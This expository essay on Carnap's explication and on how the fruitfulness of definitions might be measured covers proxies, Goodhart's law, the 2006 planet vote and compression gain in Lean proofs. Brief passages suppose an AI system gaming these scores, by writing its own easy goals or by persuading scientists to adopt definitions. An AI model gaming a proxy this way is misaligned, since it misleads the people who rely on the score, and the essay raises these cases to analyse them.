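# Measuring whether a definition is fruitful, and what goes wrong when the measure is optimized

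## What a fruitful definition is and what can stand in for fruitfulness

Philosophers and scientists call a definition fruitful when adopting it advances inquiry, as when people use it to prove theorems, discover laws, or design experiments. Whether anyone can measure fruitfulness is a question for the philosophy of science. It has recently become a practical question too, because AI systems can now propose large numbers of definitions and someone has to choose among them.

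The usual starting point is the work of Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970), a German-born philosopher who wanted philosophy to form its concepts as carefully as the sciences do. Carnap gave the name *explication* to the replacement of a vague concept with a more exact one for a theoretical purpose. The old, vague concept is the *explicandum*, and the new concept that replaces it is the *explicatum*. When a chemist writes "NaCl" where a cook would say "salt", the cook's concept is the explicandum and the chemist's is the explicatum. The replacement holds only inside the theory. Nobody has to ask for sodium chloride across the dinner table, as Pinder (2017) remarks in *Does Experimental Philosophy Have a Role to Play in Carnapian Explication?*

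An explication has no correct answer. The explicandum is vague, so nothing exact exists for the explicatum to match, and Carnap concluded that one can only ask whether a proposal is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than a rival. Österblom (2025), in *Broadening Explication*, a thesis on the method, sets out the four requirements that Carnap used for that judgement:

- Similarity: people can use the explicatum in most of the cases where they used the explicandum, though the two may differ considerably.
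- Exactness: explicit rules, for instance a definition, fix the use of the explicatum and connect it to a system of scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: the explicatum is "useful for the formulation of many universal statements".
- Simplicity: the explicatum is as simple as the other three requirements permit.

Carnap used "universal statements" to mean empirical laws for an empirical concept and logical theorems for a logical one. Later philosophers have found this too narrow and would also include, for example, answers to significant questions. But Carnap's definition appeals to anyone who wants a measurement, because laws and theorems look like things one could count.

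### From "warmer" to temperature

Carnap's best-known worked case concerns heat. People sort things into hot, warm and cold, and they also say that one thing is warmer than another. Scientists later began to assign numbers. Carnap treated temperature as an explicatum for "warmer" in the sense of warmer to the skin.

Similarity requires that when one body feels warmer than another, its temperature should in most cases be higher. The match can't be perfect because skin is an unreliable guide. In an example that Österblom quotes, someone enters a moderately heated room twice, first from an overheated room and later from the cold outside. The room feels warmer on the second visit, but the thermometer reads the same. Nobody counts this against the concept of temperature. People have grown used to trusting the thermometer over their skin, and they now say that they were wrong about the room.

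For exactness, Pinder points to the thermometer, because the rules for using the word "temperature" refer to an instrument that two people can read when they disagree. The numbers also allow finer distinctions. A good thermometer can separate two rooms that feel the same but differ by a tenth of a degree. Österblom rightly distinguishes this gain from Carnap's official requirement, which asks only for exact rules of use, since many good explications involve no numbers.

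Temperature is a far more fruitful concept than "warmer". Pinder's example is the ideal gas law, *pV = nRT*, which relates the pressure *p* and volume *V* of an amount *n* of gas to its temperature *T*, with *R* a constant. The word "warmer" is enough to say that gas in a sealed tank pushes harder on the walls as it gets warmer, but calculating how much harder requires temperature. Heating the tank from 300 to 330 kelvin, for example, raises the pressure by a tenth. Temperature also appears in many other important laws, which was Carnap's only evidence that the concept is fruitful.

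As for simplicity, Carnap (1968), in *O explikaci*, the Czech translation of the chapter that sets out the method, considers a rival concept on which two bodies have the same temperature whenever they feel the same. This concept would be closer to the explicandum, but Carnap rejected it because both its definition and the laws containing it would be more complicated. The difficulty appears with three bowls of water, each slightly hotter than the last. The first may feel the same as the second, and the second the same as the third, while the first and third feel different. "Same temperature" would then not be transitive, so no assignment of one number to each bowl could match it.

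### Why fruitfulness is hard to check

A careful reader can check most of Carnap's criteria as soon as someone proposes a definition. They can check similarity by applying the definition to familiar cases, and exactness by reading its rules. They can judge simplicity partly from the definition's form, but he also meant the simplicity of the laws that connect the concept to others, and those laws may come later.

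Whether a definition is fruitful depends almost entirely on what comes later. Carnap imagines that physicists had learned to measure the expansion of mercury and had defined temperature as they actually did, but had then found no important laws containing it. They would have dropped the concept as unfruitful and made do with "warmer". Since the definition in this story is identical to the one physicists kept, a reader could not tell from the definition alone whether such laws would be found.

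There are real cases too. Carnap reports that psychologists sometimes defined a quantity by an exact description of tests, expecting to find laws connecting the scores with other things. When they found none, they discarded the concept, even though it was exact.

*Ex-ante features* of a definition are properties that people can assess when it first appears, such as its length or the clarity of its rules. *Ex-post features* depend on how people later use it. Fruitfulness in Carnap's sense is an ex-post feature, though people can sometimes predict it well. For example, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of a fish, roughly any animal that lives in water, with a narrower one that Carnap called "piscis": cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life. They could have chosen an equally exact concept that included whales and seals and was much closer to ordinary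 usage. According to Carnap, they preferred piscis because it "promised to be much more fruitful". They had good grounds for this forecast, because they had already found that animals living in water have few other properties in common, while members of the narrower class share many.

Fruitfulness is hard to judge even in hindsight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, treats fruitfulness as comparative, in that the explicatum should be more fruitful than the explicandum was. Establishing this requires knowing how far inquiry would have got with the old concept, and nobody can rerun history to find out. It is also hard to divide credit for a result among the concepts it uses. The gas law, for example, needs pressure and volume as much as temperature. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, argues that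 the adequacy of an explicatum depends largely on criteria that apply to the whole theory around it, and that there are no exact rules for weighing those criteria against one another.

Carnap asked for "many" universal statements, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* points out, he did not pursue the question of how to tell such statements apart and count them, even though trivial changes can turn any one of them into endlessly many. For example, if all metals expand when heated, then all metals expand when heated on a Tuesday. A physicist would ignore such variants, but a counting rule has to exclude them explicitly, and it is not obvious how. In *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015) call fruitfulness both the least developed and the most interesting of Carnap's requirements.

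Exactness is much easier to check than fruitfulness, but Carnap's own examples tell against settling for it, whatever his considered ranking of the two was. People abandoned the psychological tests even though they were exact, and Brun observes that piscis would be a better concept for zoology than fish even if it were just as vague. Carnap did once write that greater precision was "the only essential requirement". By Pinder's account, most commentators nonetheless rank fruitfulness first, though Österblom objects, perhaps rightly, that this is a doubtful reading of Carnap.

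### What one can count instead

To put a number on fruitfulness, one has to use a *proxy*, something countable that stands in for it. The four main candidates are later theorems, use in experiments, adoption and citations. They differ in what one counts and how long one has to wait to count it.

In mathematics and logic, the closest thing to Carnap's gloss is the number of later theorems whose statements or proofs use the definition. In the ordinary literature, this count takes years and often decades, because people have to think of the theorems, prove them and publish them, and then a reader has to decide which ones depend on the definition and which merely mention it. Counting is much faster in a *formal library*, a shared body of definitions and theorems whose proofs a computer has checked. A program can find at any moment how many later items in the library refer to a given definition,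 a number known as its *usage count*. But the theorems still take time to develop, so even a good definition has a usage count of zero when it first enters the library.

For an empirical concept, the nearest equivalent is use in experiments. One can count the studies that measure or manipulate the thing defined, or use a more demanding measure and count the stable relations those studies find between it and other quantities. The choice matters. Researchers did give the tests and record the scores for the psychological concepts Carnap mentions, so those concepts could have done well on the number of studies, but they failed on the number of relations. Counting studies can begin only after someone has built an instrument and collected data, which takes at least months. Finding a relation and having other laboratories reproduce it usually takes years.

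Adoption, or *uptake*, means that the researchers for whom a concept was designed use it. One measures it by counting the people, research groups, textbooks or standards that use the concept. Adoption also tends to take years, because scientists have established habits, but there are exceptions. In 2006 the members of the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition on which a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass to be nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition. The definition had official standing at once. The astronomers had a theoretical reason for wanting it, since they needed a principled way to classify the Pluto-like bodies being found in the outer solar system. But when they voted, they could only expect the new class to be useful, because they did not yet know what they would discover with it.

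Citations of the paper that introduced a definition are the easiest stand-in to collect. The first may appear within months, and after a few years the totals begin to differ between papers. But citations are also the stand-in furthest removed from laws and theorems. An author may cite the paper to reject the definition, or for something else in it. A very successful concept can also almost stop being cited, because people don't cite a source for what everybody knows; hardly any physicist who uses temperature, for example, cites whoever introduced it.

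Every new definition starts with all four counts at zero, however useful it turns out to be. Any score available at that point must therefore come from features already known or from someone's opinion, and it is at best a prediction of one of the counts. The score can mislead because the prediction is wrong or because the count itself is a poor measure of fruitfulness.

### When the count becomes a target

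Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a proxy tends to stop tracking what it stands for once people make it a target. Suppose a call centre manager correctly notices that the most helpful staff also finish the most calls per hour, and starts paying everyone by the call. Staff learn to cut difficult callers short. Those callers ring back, which adds to the number of calls, so the hourly figure rises while fewer people get their problems solved.

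The same thing can happen to every count in the previous section. Researchers paid by the theorem could publish the mathematical equivalents of the Tuesday law, and those paid by the citation could agree to cite one another. Trivial variants are only a nuisance to whoever does the counting until the total is rewarded, and then producing them is the easiest way to earn the reward.

AI makes this more pressing because it increases the number of proposals relative to trials. A scientist who proposes a new concept has usually spent a long time on the problem and plans to be the first to try the concept out. A language model can produce a hundred candidate definitions in an afternoon, but people can't try out that many even in a year if a trial means looking for laws or running experiments. Most candidates will never get a trial, so people need some early score to choose which ones to try. A developer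 who keeps the top scorers out of thousands, or who trains a model to produce definitions that score higher, has made that score a target. If the score is optimized hard enough, it can keep rising while the definitions stop improving or get worse, which is called *over-optimization*.

Faster trials would relieve part of the problem. AI systems can prove theorems as well as propose definitions, so in mathematics it takes less time to find out how many theorems follow from a definition. But proving a trivial theorem also takes them almost no effort, so a developer who rewards a system for the number of theorems that follow from its definitions needs a way to tell which ones are worth proving.

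## Philosophical accounts of fruitfulness and whether they yield a score

Which theorems are worth proving depends on what counts as an advance, and philosophers disagree about that. Carnap's requirement of "many universal statements" rests on the idea that inquiry aims at laws and theorems. Later philosophers have mostly agreed with him that a fruitful concept furthers inquiry, but they give inquiry other aims, so each would count something different.

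### What to count

Counting laws and theorems is awkward even within a single science. Justus (2011), in *Carnap on concept determination*, describes two ways in which ecologists have made the old idea of a "balance of nature" exact. The first comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems. An equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if a small enough disturbance never takes the community far from it. Formally, for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that if |*x(t₀)* − *e*| < δ, then |*x(t)* − *e*| < ε at every later time *t*, where *x(t)* is the amounts of each species at time *t* and *e* is the amounts at equilibrium. The second, due to the ecologist David Tilman, divides a community's average total biomass by the standard deviation of that total. A meadow that averages 500 grams of plants per square metre, with a standard deviation of 50, has a stability of 10.

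Lyapunov's definition comes with a mathematical theory that gives ecologists many theorems, but they rarely have an accurate model of a real community to apply them to, and they can't observe a community indefinitely. Tilman's definition has much less theory behind it, but ecologists can compute it from field data and look for regularities. Carnap doesn't say how many theorems about models are worth one regularity about meadows, so we can't tell which definition is more fruitful by counting.

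Philip Kitcher thinks it is a mistake to look for universal statements in much of science, including biology. His example, which Pinder quotes, is fitness. Evolutionary biologists measure it by counting offspring. Philosophers resisted that definition because they wanted a law that fitter traits become more common, and the law is trivial if being fitter just means leaving more offspring. So they developed subtler concepts, such as fitness as a propensity. Biologists mostly ignored these concepts. They explain evolution by combining mathematical models with data on what causes some component of fitness, and according to Kitcher they don't need a grand law.

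Kitcher proposes that the sciences aim to answer significant questions, and that a question may be significant for practical reasons or simply because people are curious. For the concept of a gene he gives four:

- Can one reduce genetics to physics and chemistry?
- Can one make sense of the phrase "gene for X" without falling into genetic determinism?
- How can one find the genes in a completely sequenced genome?
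- How does one distinguish genomes by their relative complexity?

One could score a definition of "gene" by counting how many of Kitcher's four questions it helps answer, but the score wouldn't mean much. A laboratory could test a definition on gene-finding by checking how many known genes a program based on it recovers, but there is no comparable test for whether genetics reduces to chemistry, and philosophers could argue about that indefinitely. Counting also treats the questions as equally important, while a biologist might prefer a definition that helps only with gene-finding to one that helps with the other three. Finally, the score depends on which questions are listed. If the list included forty minor questions, they would outweigh the four that Kitcher cares about.

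Dutilh Novaes and Reck hold that an explication should produce new knowledge about the phenomena the old concept was meant to describe, specifically results that people could not have reached with the old concept, or only with much more difficulty. On this view an explicatum has to differ from the explicandum to be of any use, so fruitfulness is in tension with similarity. A score for fruitfulness would then have to count pieces of knowledge, which are no easier to separate and count than laws.

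They do give examples with numbers, though. The Goldberg rule is a formula that uses personality test results to classify psychiatric patients as neurotic or psychotic. It is right in 70% of cases, while expert judgement is right in 55% to 67%. Dutilh Novaes and Reck are careful not to call such formulas explications. The comparison works because the formula and the experts answer the same question, and researchers have a standard for marking the answers. Both conditions are usually missing for new concepts.

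Pinder later proposed the Relevant-Goals Account, which is meant to keep what is good in all these proposals. On this account, a concept is fruitful to the extent that replacing the old concept with it would facilitate progress, "through the ordinary course of inquiry", towards the relevant theoretical goals. The relevant goals are those that the person or institution has in proposing the concept. A goal is theoretical, at least in science, if achieving it would in itself make some theory better, for example by widening its scope or letting it explain more. Carnap's account covers the special case in which the goal is to formulate universal statements, and Kitcher's covers the case in which the goal is to answer significant questions.

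A theorist can use the account to decide what to look at, but Pinder does not claim that it yields a number. Progress is usually qualitative, there is no general algorithm for comparing two candidates, and theorists who share the same goals may reach different verdicts without either being mistaken. Pinder nonetheless thinks many cases are clear-cut, such as the definition of a planet.

### Two definitions of a planet

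The discovery of Eris, a body about the size of Pluto, forced astronomers to define "planet". On 16 August 2006 the International Astronomical Union (IAU 2006) proposed that a planet is any body that orbits a star, is neither a star nor the satellite of a planet, and has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round. That would have given the Solar System twelve planets: the familiar eight, Pluto, its companion Charon, Eris, and Ceres, the largest asteroid. Another dozen candidates were on a watchlist. Eight days later the union's members instead adopted a definition that also requires a planet to have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit, which only the familiar eight have done.

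The reason the IAU (2006) gave in the preamble to that text was that names for celestial objects should "reflect our current understanding". Pinder finds two theoretical goals in the IAU's documents: clearly defined names, and a taxonomy that reflects current understanding. He considers the two definitions equally clear. Both replace a list of planets with explicit rules, but neither specifies exactly how round a planet must be, and the adopted one also doesn't specify how clear its orbit must be.

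On the other goal he prefers the adopted definition, for a reason he takes from the astronomer Steven Soter. In *What is a Planet?*, Soter (2006) treats a planet as the end product of a process in which the disk of matter around a young star collects into a few large bodies. To measure how far a body has got in this process, Soter divides its mass by the combined mass of everything else in its orbital zone. The ratio is above 5,000 for each of the eight planets, but only 0.33 for Ceres, 0.1 for Eris and 0.07 for Pluto. The eight have swept up or scattered their neighbours, while the others stopped growing too early to do so. The clause about clearing the neighbourhood therefore marks a real difference in how these bodies developed, and the draft had no equivalent clause.

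Counting laws would not have helped the astronomers choose, even if they had waited for new ones, because each definition can express nearly everything that the other can. The union also defined a "dwarf planet", which orbits the Sun and is round but has not cleared its neighbourhood and is not a satellite. Any law about the draft's planets in our Solar System is therefore a law about planets, dwarf planets and Charon under the adopted definitions. Any law about the adopted definition's planets is a law about the draft's planets that have cleared their orbits. Astronomers can therefore state any law using either definition, with a few extra words. One could count how often the word "planet" is enough by itself, but the result would depend on which branch of astronomy publishes more laws.

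The case is less clear-cut than Pinder suggests, because different goals favour different definitions. The adopted definition requires a planet to orbit "the Sun", so it does not cover planets around other stars, whereas the draft did. Pinder's simplified versions of both definitions refer to the Sun, which hides this difference. *Classification and Nomenclature of Planets in the Mass-Radius Plane* (2025) lists the omission among the problems that have since led people to propose many new definitions. An astronomer who studied planets around other stars could reasonably have voted for the draft.

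Planetary geologists had reason to dislike both definitions, since neither generally admits large moons. Metzger, Grundy and colleagues (2021), in *Moons Are Planets*, argue that the most useful class for planetary science consists of geologically complex bodies, whatever they orbit, and so includes large moons. In a limited search, they found 149 examples, starting in the 1960s, of scientists calling moons planets, often while discussing an atmosphere, an ocean or a magnetic field. They did not set out to measure how often scientists avoid the word, so the examples show that some researchers use it this way, and seem to do so naturally, but not that this usage is the norm.

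Metzger and colleagues also raise doubt about whether the preamble gives the goals that drove the decision. They say the union's leaders were in a hurry because they had no agreed procedure for naming Eris until they knew whether it was a planet, and that some astronomers argued the public would not accept a large number of planets. Neither concern is a theoretical goal in Pinder's sense. Metzger and colleagues oppose the definition, but on the naming problem they can quote the union's own president. If Pinder's account is right, a verdict on the vote depends on which goals one attributes to the union, and reading its resolution may not be enough to identify them.

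### Scoring against goals fixed in advance

Once people agree on a sufficiently specific goal, they can score some aspects of a definition quite well. If the goal is to separate bodies that dominate their orbits from bodies that don't, one can measure what share of known bodies a proposed test can classify. Margot (2015), in *A Quantitative Criterion for Defining Planets*, gives a test that uses only the star's mass, the planet's mass and the planet's orbital period to estimate whether the planet could clear its orbital zone within a set time, such as the main part of the star's lifetime. Margot could immediately classify 99% of known exoplanets (planets of other stars) with this test, while the International Astronomical Union's wording, read literally, classifies none of them as planets.

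One can also measure how much a classification depends on its threshold. With Soter's ratio, any threshold between 1 and 5,000 picks out the same eight bodies. Roundness comes in degrees with no comparable gap, which is why the draft needed a watchlist. This counts against Pinder's judgement that the definitions were equally clear. The definition adopted by vote settled how many known planets the Solar System had, which the draft would not have done. The advantage is smaller than it looks, because the union still had to promise a separate process for deciding which borderline objects were dwarf planets.

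People can compute scores of this kind before anyone has adopted the definition, which is a great practical advantage over counting later theorems or citations. But the scores measure only how well a definition serves the goal, so a definition can score perfectly even if the goal is pointless.

Combining several goals is harder. If the draft gets one point for covering other stars and none for reflecting how planets form, and the adopted definition gets the reverse, the two tie under equal weights. Under any other weights, the definition that serves the heavier goal wins. Pinder assumes equal weights to keep the discussion simple. A committee that needs a total has to choose weights, and in 2006 astronomers disagreed about them.

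On Pinder's account, whoever proposes a definition also sets the goals it should meet, and Pinder recommends that they keep revising those goals as they learn more. This is sensible for a researcher, but in a competition a contestant could revise the goals until their definition met them. Pinder does require that a goal improve some theory, and allows that there may be independent reasons to reject it, as many philosophers now reject the project of reducing all scientific statements to statements about sense-data. These limits still permit easy goals. For example, Pinder counts providing clearly defined names as a legitimate goal, and almost any exact definition achieves it as soon as people adopt it. An AI system that wrote both the goals and the definitions could therefore get a perfect score without telling anyone anything new. To avoid this, someone other than the proposer should fix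 the goals before seeing the candidate definitions.

Without a goal, people tend to score what they can see in the definition itself. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), language models repeatedly repair a definition in response to counterexamples, starting from a simple one such as "A person you like who also likes you" for a friend. Another language model then rates the results from 1 to 5 on accuracy (how well they capture the concept) and on conciseness. These ratings suit the task of analysing a concept people already have. Accuracy is close to Carnap's similarity, and conciseness is close to part of his simplicity. Both would be a bad guide to fruitfulness, because a rater who took the everyday concept of a fish as the standard would have to mark piscis down for leaving out whales.

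### Is adoption part of fruitfulness?

Pinder (2017) also suggested that adoption can itself contribute to a concept's fruitfulness, which bears on whether adoption is a good measure. If biologists ignore the philosophers' concepts of fitness, it is natural to say that those concepts have not been very fruitful for biology, whatever laws one could state with them. Pinder left open whether actual or likely adoption matters. He doubted that adoption is ever enough by itself, but thought that it might sometimes be necessary, as in the planet case, where the union wanted astronomers to share a single concept.

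Koch, in *Carnapian Explications, Experimental Philosophy, and Fruitful Concepts*, objects that this conflates two kinds of success. A new biological classification may fail because it is arbitrary and supports no interesting generalizations, or because nobody uses it. For Koch, fruitfulness concerns only what would happen if people used the concept. Whether they will use it depends on many other things, including fashion, habit and the influence of its supporters. In a racist community, a racist concept might be more likely to be adopted than its rivals. If adoption adds to fruitfulness, then, other things being equal, the concept is more fruitful because it is racist, which Koch reasonably finds unacceptable. He adds that, when things go well, a concept's fruitfulness explains why scientists adopt it, rather than the reverse.

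One of Pinder's three arguments for his proposal was that theorists often intend others to adopt their concepts. Koch agrees, but says this only shows that they want practical success as well as theoretical success. Pinder also appealed to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that a mature science needs a consensus on what good work looks like. Such a consensus plausibly requires shared concepts. Koch replies that something can be necessary for a good thing without being good in the same way. For example, making the right moral judgement sometimes requires hard thinking, but hard thinking isn't itself morally good, since planning a murder can require it too.

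The remaining argument was that shared concepts help people communicate and make collective knowledge possible. Pinder suggests that before 2006 one could not properly say astronomers as a group knew whether Pluto was a planet, because they had no sufficiently shared concept of a planet. Koch answers that such knowledge is worth having only if its concepts are already fruitful. If the union had adopted a vague and obscure definition, astronomers would have gained little by sharing it.

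Koch's objections seem right for most concepts, but they are less convincing for concepts whose whole purpose is to be shared. For example, no particular length is much better as a unit than its near neighbours, but laboratories need to use the same one. If two proposed units are equally convenient, the one that people are more likely to adopt will do more for science. Koch could still classify this as practical success, and the disagreement would then be partly about which kind of success to call "fruitfulness".

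Pinder's Relevant-Goals Account is closer to Koch's position than the 2017 proposal was. On this account, a concept's fruitfulness depends on what replacing the old concept with it *would* facilitate. The replacement is assumed, so a concept is not less fruitful merely because people are unlikely to accept it. Adoption can still matter when it is part of a relevant goal. If an institution sets out to standardise the concepts in its field, and this would improve the field's theories, every researcher who adopts its definition brings that goal nearer. Pinder's later analysis of the planet vote does not list standardisation among the relevant goals, although the earlier paper had attributed that aim to the union. Koch, Löhr and Pinder (2023) have since surveyed the field in *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering*. They discuss the difficulty of getting people to adopt new concepts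 as an "implementation problem", but deliberately leave out their own evaluations of the theories they cover.

The dispute matters to anyone who wants to use adoption as a score. Suppose the editor of a leading journal starts to require a certain definition, and the share of papers using it rises from 10% to 90%. If adoption is part of fruitfulness in that field, the editor has made the definition more fruitful, and the higher share is direct evidence of that. On Koch's view, the definition is exactly as fruitful as before, and the share has become worse evidence of fruitfulness because authors now have a reason to use the definition that is unrelated to its merits. Similarly, a language model trained to propose definitions that scientists adopt might learn to argue for them more persuasively. On the 2017 proposal, this could increase part of what makes the definitions fruitful, but on Koch's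 view it only makes adoption a worse measure of fruitfulness.

Koch still thinks that if a scientific community works well, its willingness to adopt a concept is a good but defeasible reason to think the concept fruitful. He suggests asking researchers whether they would use it. Pinder had suggested asking them whether the new concept captures the central features of the old one, but Koch points out that the old concept would always do best on that test. Koch's question is better, and researchers can answer it before the concept has any track record.

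The planet vote was a poor test of this kind. The union cannot legally enforce its definitions, as its then president acknowledged in *IAU Planet Definition Committee* (Ekers 2006), so it depends on astronomers' willingness to use them. According to Metzger and colleagues, the leadership kept the draft secret until the meeting had begun, a group of opponents wrote its replacement in about four days, and only a little over 400 members voted. Few planetary geologists attended. Witnesses disagree about the margin. Ekers recalled that the resolution passed comfortably without a count, while the chair of the committee behind the draft, watching online, thought that about six votes had decided it. The definition has since entered textbooks, but many planetary scientists reject it, so it would look successful by a count of textbooks but perhaps not by a count of papers on the geology of Titan. *The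 Reclassification of Asteroids from Planets to Non-Planets* (2018) recommends that the union withdraw the definition and stop using votes to create "the illusion of scientific consensus".

### Accidental benefits and gamed ones

Pinder's phrase "through the ordinary course of inquiry" excludes flukes. Suppose a chemist reads a muddled definition of an acid and, while refuting it, thinks of a much better one. The muddled definition led to progress, but we wouldn't call it fruitful. Pinder excludes such cases because the progress came from reacting to the concept rather than using it.

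The same phrase only partly excludes gaming. Pinder's account would give no credit for trivial variants such as the Tuesday law even without the phrase, because they bring nobody nearer to a worthwhile goal and so there is no progress to attribute.

In a subtler case, a wealthy sponsor pays fifty good researchers to work with a new definition. They make real discoveries by using the definition in the normal way, and funding research is an ordinary part of science. But the same fifty people might have discovered just as much with the old concept. Pinder's account can handle this if one compares the two concepts with equal effort behind each, but simply counting the discoveries will credit the definition with the effect of the money.

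Persuasion is the hardest case to exclude. If standardising a field's concepts is a legitimate theoretical goal, then a campaign that persuades researchers to share a definition advances that goal, even if its arguments are well written but weak. Scientists have always tried to persuade one another to use their terms, and Pinder gives no test for when such persuasion stops being ordinary.

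## Counting later theorems: the logic and the history of mathematics

Counting the theorems that a definition leads to poses a logical difficulty, even when nobody is trying to game the count. Mathematics otherwise looks like the easiest place to measure fruitfulness by counting, because mathematicians state their definitions exactly and publish their theorems, and whether a theorem holds does not depend on instruments or funding.

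### Why a raw count measures effort

An *explicit* definition introduces a new expression as equivalent to a longer one built from existing vocabulary. We can therefore replace the new expression with the longer one wherever it occurs, a property logicians call *eliminability*. Suppose a proof mentions prime numbers but the theorem it establishes does not. Replacing "prime" with "number greater than 1 divisible only by 1 and itself" throughout gives a proof of the same theorem without the word. So the number of theorems in the old vocabulary that become provable only because of an explicit definition is always zero, however good the definition is.

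Counting theorems that contain the new word is no better, because every definition has infinitely many. Take a concept invented to be useless. Call a positive whole number *evenish* if it is even or equal to 35. All of the following are true:

- There are infinitely many evenish numbers.
- 2 is the only evenish prime.
- The sum of two evenish numbers is evenish unless exactly one of them is 35.
- The product of two evenish numbers is evenish unless both of them are 35.
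- If *n* is evenish and greater than 2, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*.

Anyone could extend this list indefinitely, so its length shows only how long they worked on it. Giving more weight to difficult theorems would not help. The last item follows from Fermat's Last Theorem, which took more than 350 years to prove, but the concept of an evenish number contributed nothing to the proof.

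Giving less weight to theorems with easy proofs would be worse, because a good definition can make an important theorem easy to prove, and the score would penalise the definition for this. Tappenden's *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions* quotes a textbook by Michael Spivak on Stokes' theorem, which relates an integral over a region to one over its boundary. Spivak remarks that the theorem is trivial because its terms have been properly defined, and that it has significant consequences.

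A definition's fruitfulness therefore depends on which of its consequences are significant. Tappenden suggests that a consequence is significant if it helps answer a "why?" question that mathematicians are asking, though he does not think explanation is the only thing that counts. This is close to Kitcher's view, and it too requires someone to judge the questions. Many mathematicians would probably be happy with that. Avigad's *Mathematical Understanding* (2026) opens with a remark by the geometer William Thurston that mathematicians are not trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". Thurston measured success by whether the work helps people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly.

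### Compression gain

A more promising approach is to measure a definition's *compression gain*, which is the length it saves in a fixed body of statements and proofs, minus the length of the definition itself.

Suppose that a condition takes 40 symbols to write and occurs 100 times in the fixed body, for a total of 4,000 symbols. With a one-symbol name for the condition, the definition takes 41 symbols and the uses take 100, which saves 3,859. In general, naming a condition of *L* symbols that occurs *n* times gives a gain of *nL* − (*L* + 1 + *n*). For a 40-symbol condition, the gain is −2 if it occurs once and 37 if it occurs twice.

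This rules out "evenish". Mathematicians hardly ever need the condition "even or equal to 35", so the definition adds its own length and shortens almost nothing else. Rewriting theorems about even numbers in terms of "evenish" makes them longer, because "even" becomes "evenish and not 35".

Definitions can shorten a text enormously when they build on one another. If each definition in a chain mentions the previous one twice, writing out the tenth in full takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies of the starting expression, and the twentieth takes more than a million. Mathematicians could in principle do without such definitions, but the resulting text would be too long to read.

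A definition can also make a general rule available that shortens many proofs. *The Right Definition* (2012), a post on the blog *Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP*, gives an example from the work of the number theorist Atle Selberg on the distribution of primes. The identity to prove is

Λ(*n*) log *n* + Σ Λ(*d*)Λ(*n*/*d*) = Σ *μ*(*d*) log²(*n*/*d*),

where both sums run over the divisors *d* of *n*. Here Λ(*n*) is log *p* if *n* is a power of a prime *p*, and 0 otherwise. The function *μ*(*n*) is 0 if some prime divides *n* more than once, and otherwise 1 or −1 depending on whether *n* has an even or odd number of prime factors.

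The proof uses two definitions. The product *f* ∗ *g* has the value Σ *f*(*d*)*g*(*n*/*d*) at *n*, and the "derivative" *f*′ has the value *f*(*n*) log *n*. These obey the product rule from calculus, (*f* ∗ *g*)′ = *f*′ ∗ *g* + *f* ∗ *g*′. Let *u* be the function that is always 1. Two basic facts are that Λ ∗ *u* = *u*′, and that multiplying by *μ* undoes multiplication by *u*. Differentiating Λ ∗ *u* = *u*′ gives Λ′ ∗ *u* + Λ ∗ *u*′ = *u*″. Replacing *u*′ with Λ ∗ *u* and multiplying by *μ* then gives Λ′ + Λ ∗ Λ = *u*″ ∗ *μ*, which is the identity.

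The proof is short partly because it relies on the two definitions and the product rule, which is proved separately. A fair calculation has to include the length of the definitions and of the rule's proof. For one identity, the gain might be small or negative, but it grows as number theorists use the same product for other results.

A proposer who may add to the body can easily inflate the compression gain. They could publish 10,000 trivial theorems with the condition for "evenish" written out in full, and then propose the definition. If the condition takes 40 symbols, the definition has a gain of 389,959, about a hundred times that of the useful definition above. To prevent this, whoever keeps the score should fix the body before seeing any proposals. But a body fixed in advance contains only old mathematics, so the score gives no credit for questions that nobody could have thought of without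 the new concept. Adding other people's later theorems would correct this, but the score would then have to wait until those theorems appeared.

### Why proof length is an unstable yardstick

Compression gain also depends on how concisely people originally wrote the body. An extreme example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the primes, that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on November 20, 2026. He found the proof with the company's AI model Claude and released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

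The original proof had 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a rewritten version in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. The compact edition made the known proof more than 200 times shorter in five days. Both editions prove the same five theorems as the original, with identical statements. Rubinstein checked the compact edition, and it passed every test, including checks by six proof-checking programs.

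The whole compact edition has fewer than 100,000 lines of code, excluding comments and blank lines, yet a definition that saved that many lines in the original would have looked very valuable. We also can't credit the whole reduction to better definitions, because a rewrite can save lines by proving more general lemmas, removing repetition, or packing more into each line, and the line totals don't show how much each contributed.

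Published line counts differ even for a single version. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the original's files, gives 17,374,215 lines, while Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, gives 17,507,967. For the compact edition, Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a Chinese news story, reports about 76,000 lines of pure code but 113,000 in total. Counting comments and blank lines therefore increases the length by about half.

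The ideal measure would be the shortest possible proof. A program could in principle find it by checking every shorter text, but there are far too many, so people have to use the shortest proof anyone has found, which depends on how hard they have looked. Volunteers who trimmed the original had removed only about a fifth of it by 26 November. Anyone judging by their progress alone would have thought that most of those 17 million lines were necessary.

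The readable edition was then hard to shorten further, at least for a while. Dehaye reports that by the morning of 27 November contributors had merged more than 2,000 further changes, but it was still about 480,000 lines long, counting comments and blank lines. He thinks that small changes have stopped working and that a bigger step is needed. He had identified one candidate, a formula from combinatorics called the Giambelli identity, but it does not shorten the proof on its own. If it helped in combination with other ideas, scoring additions one at a time would miss that, and the same could happen with definitions.

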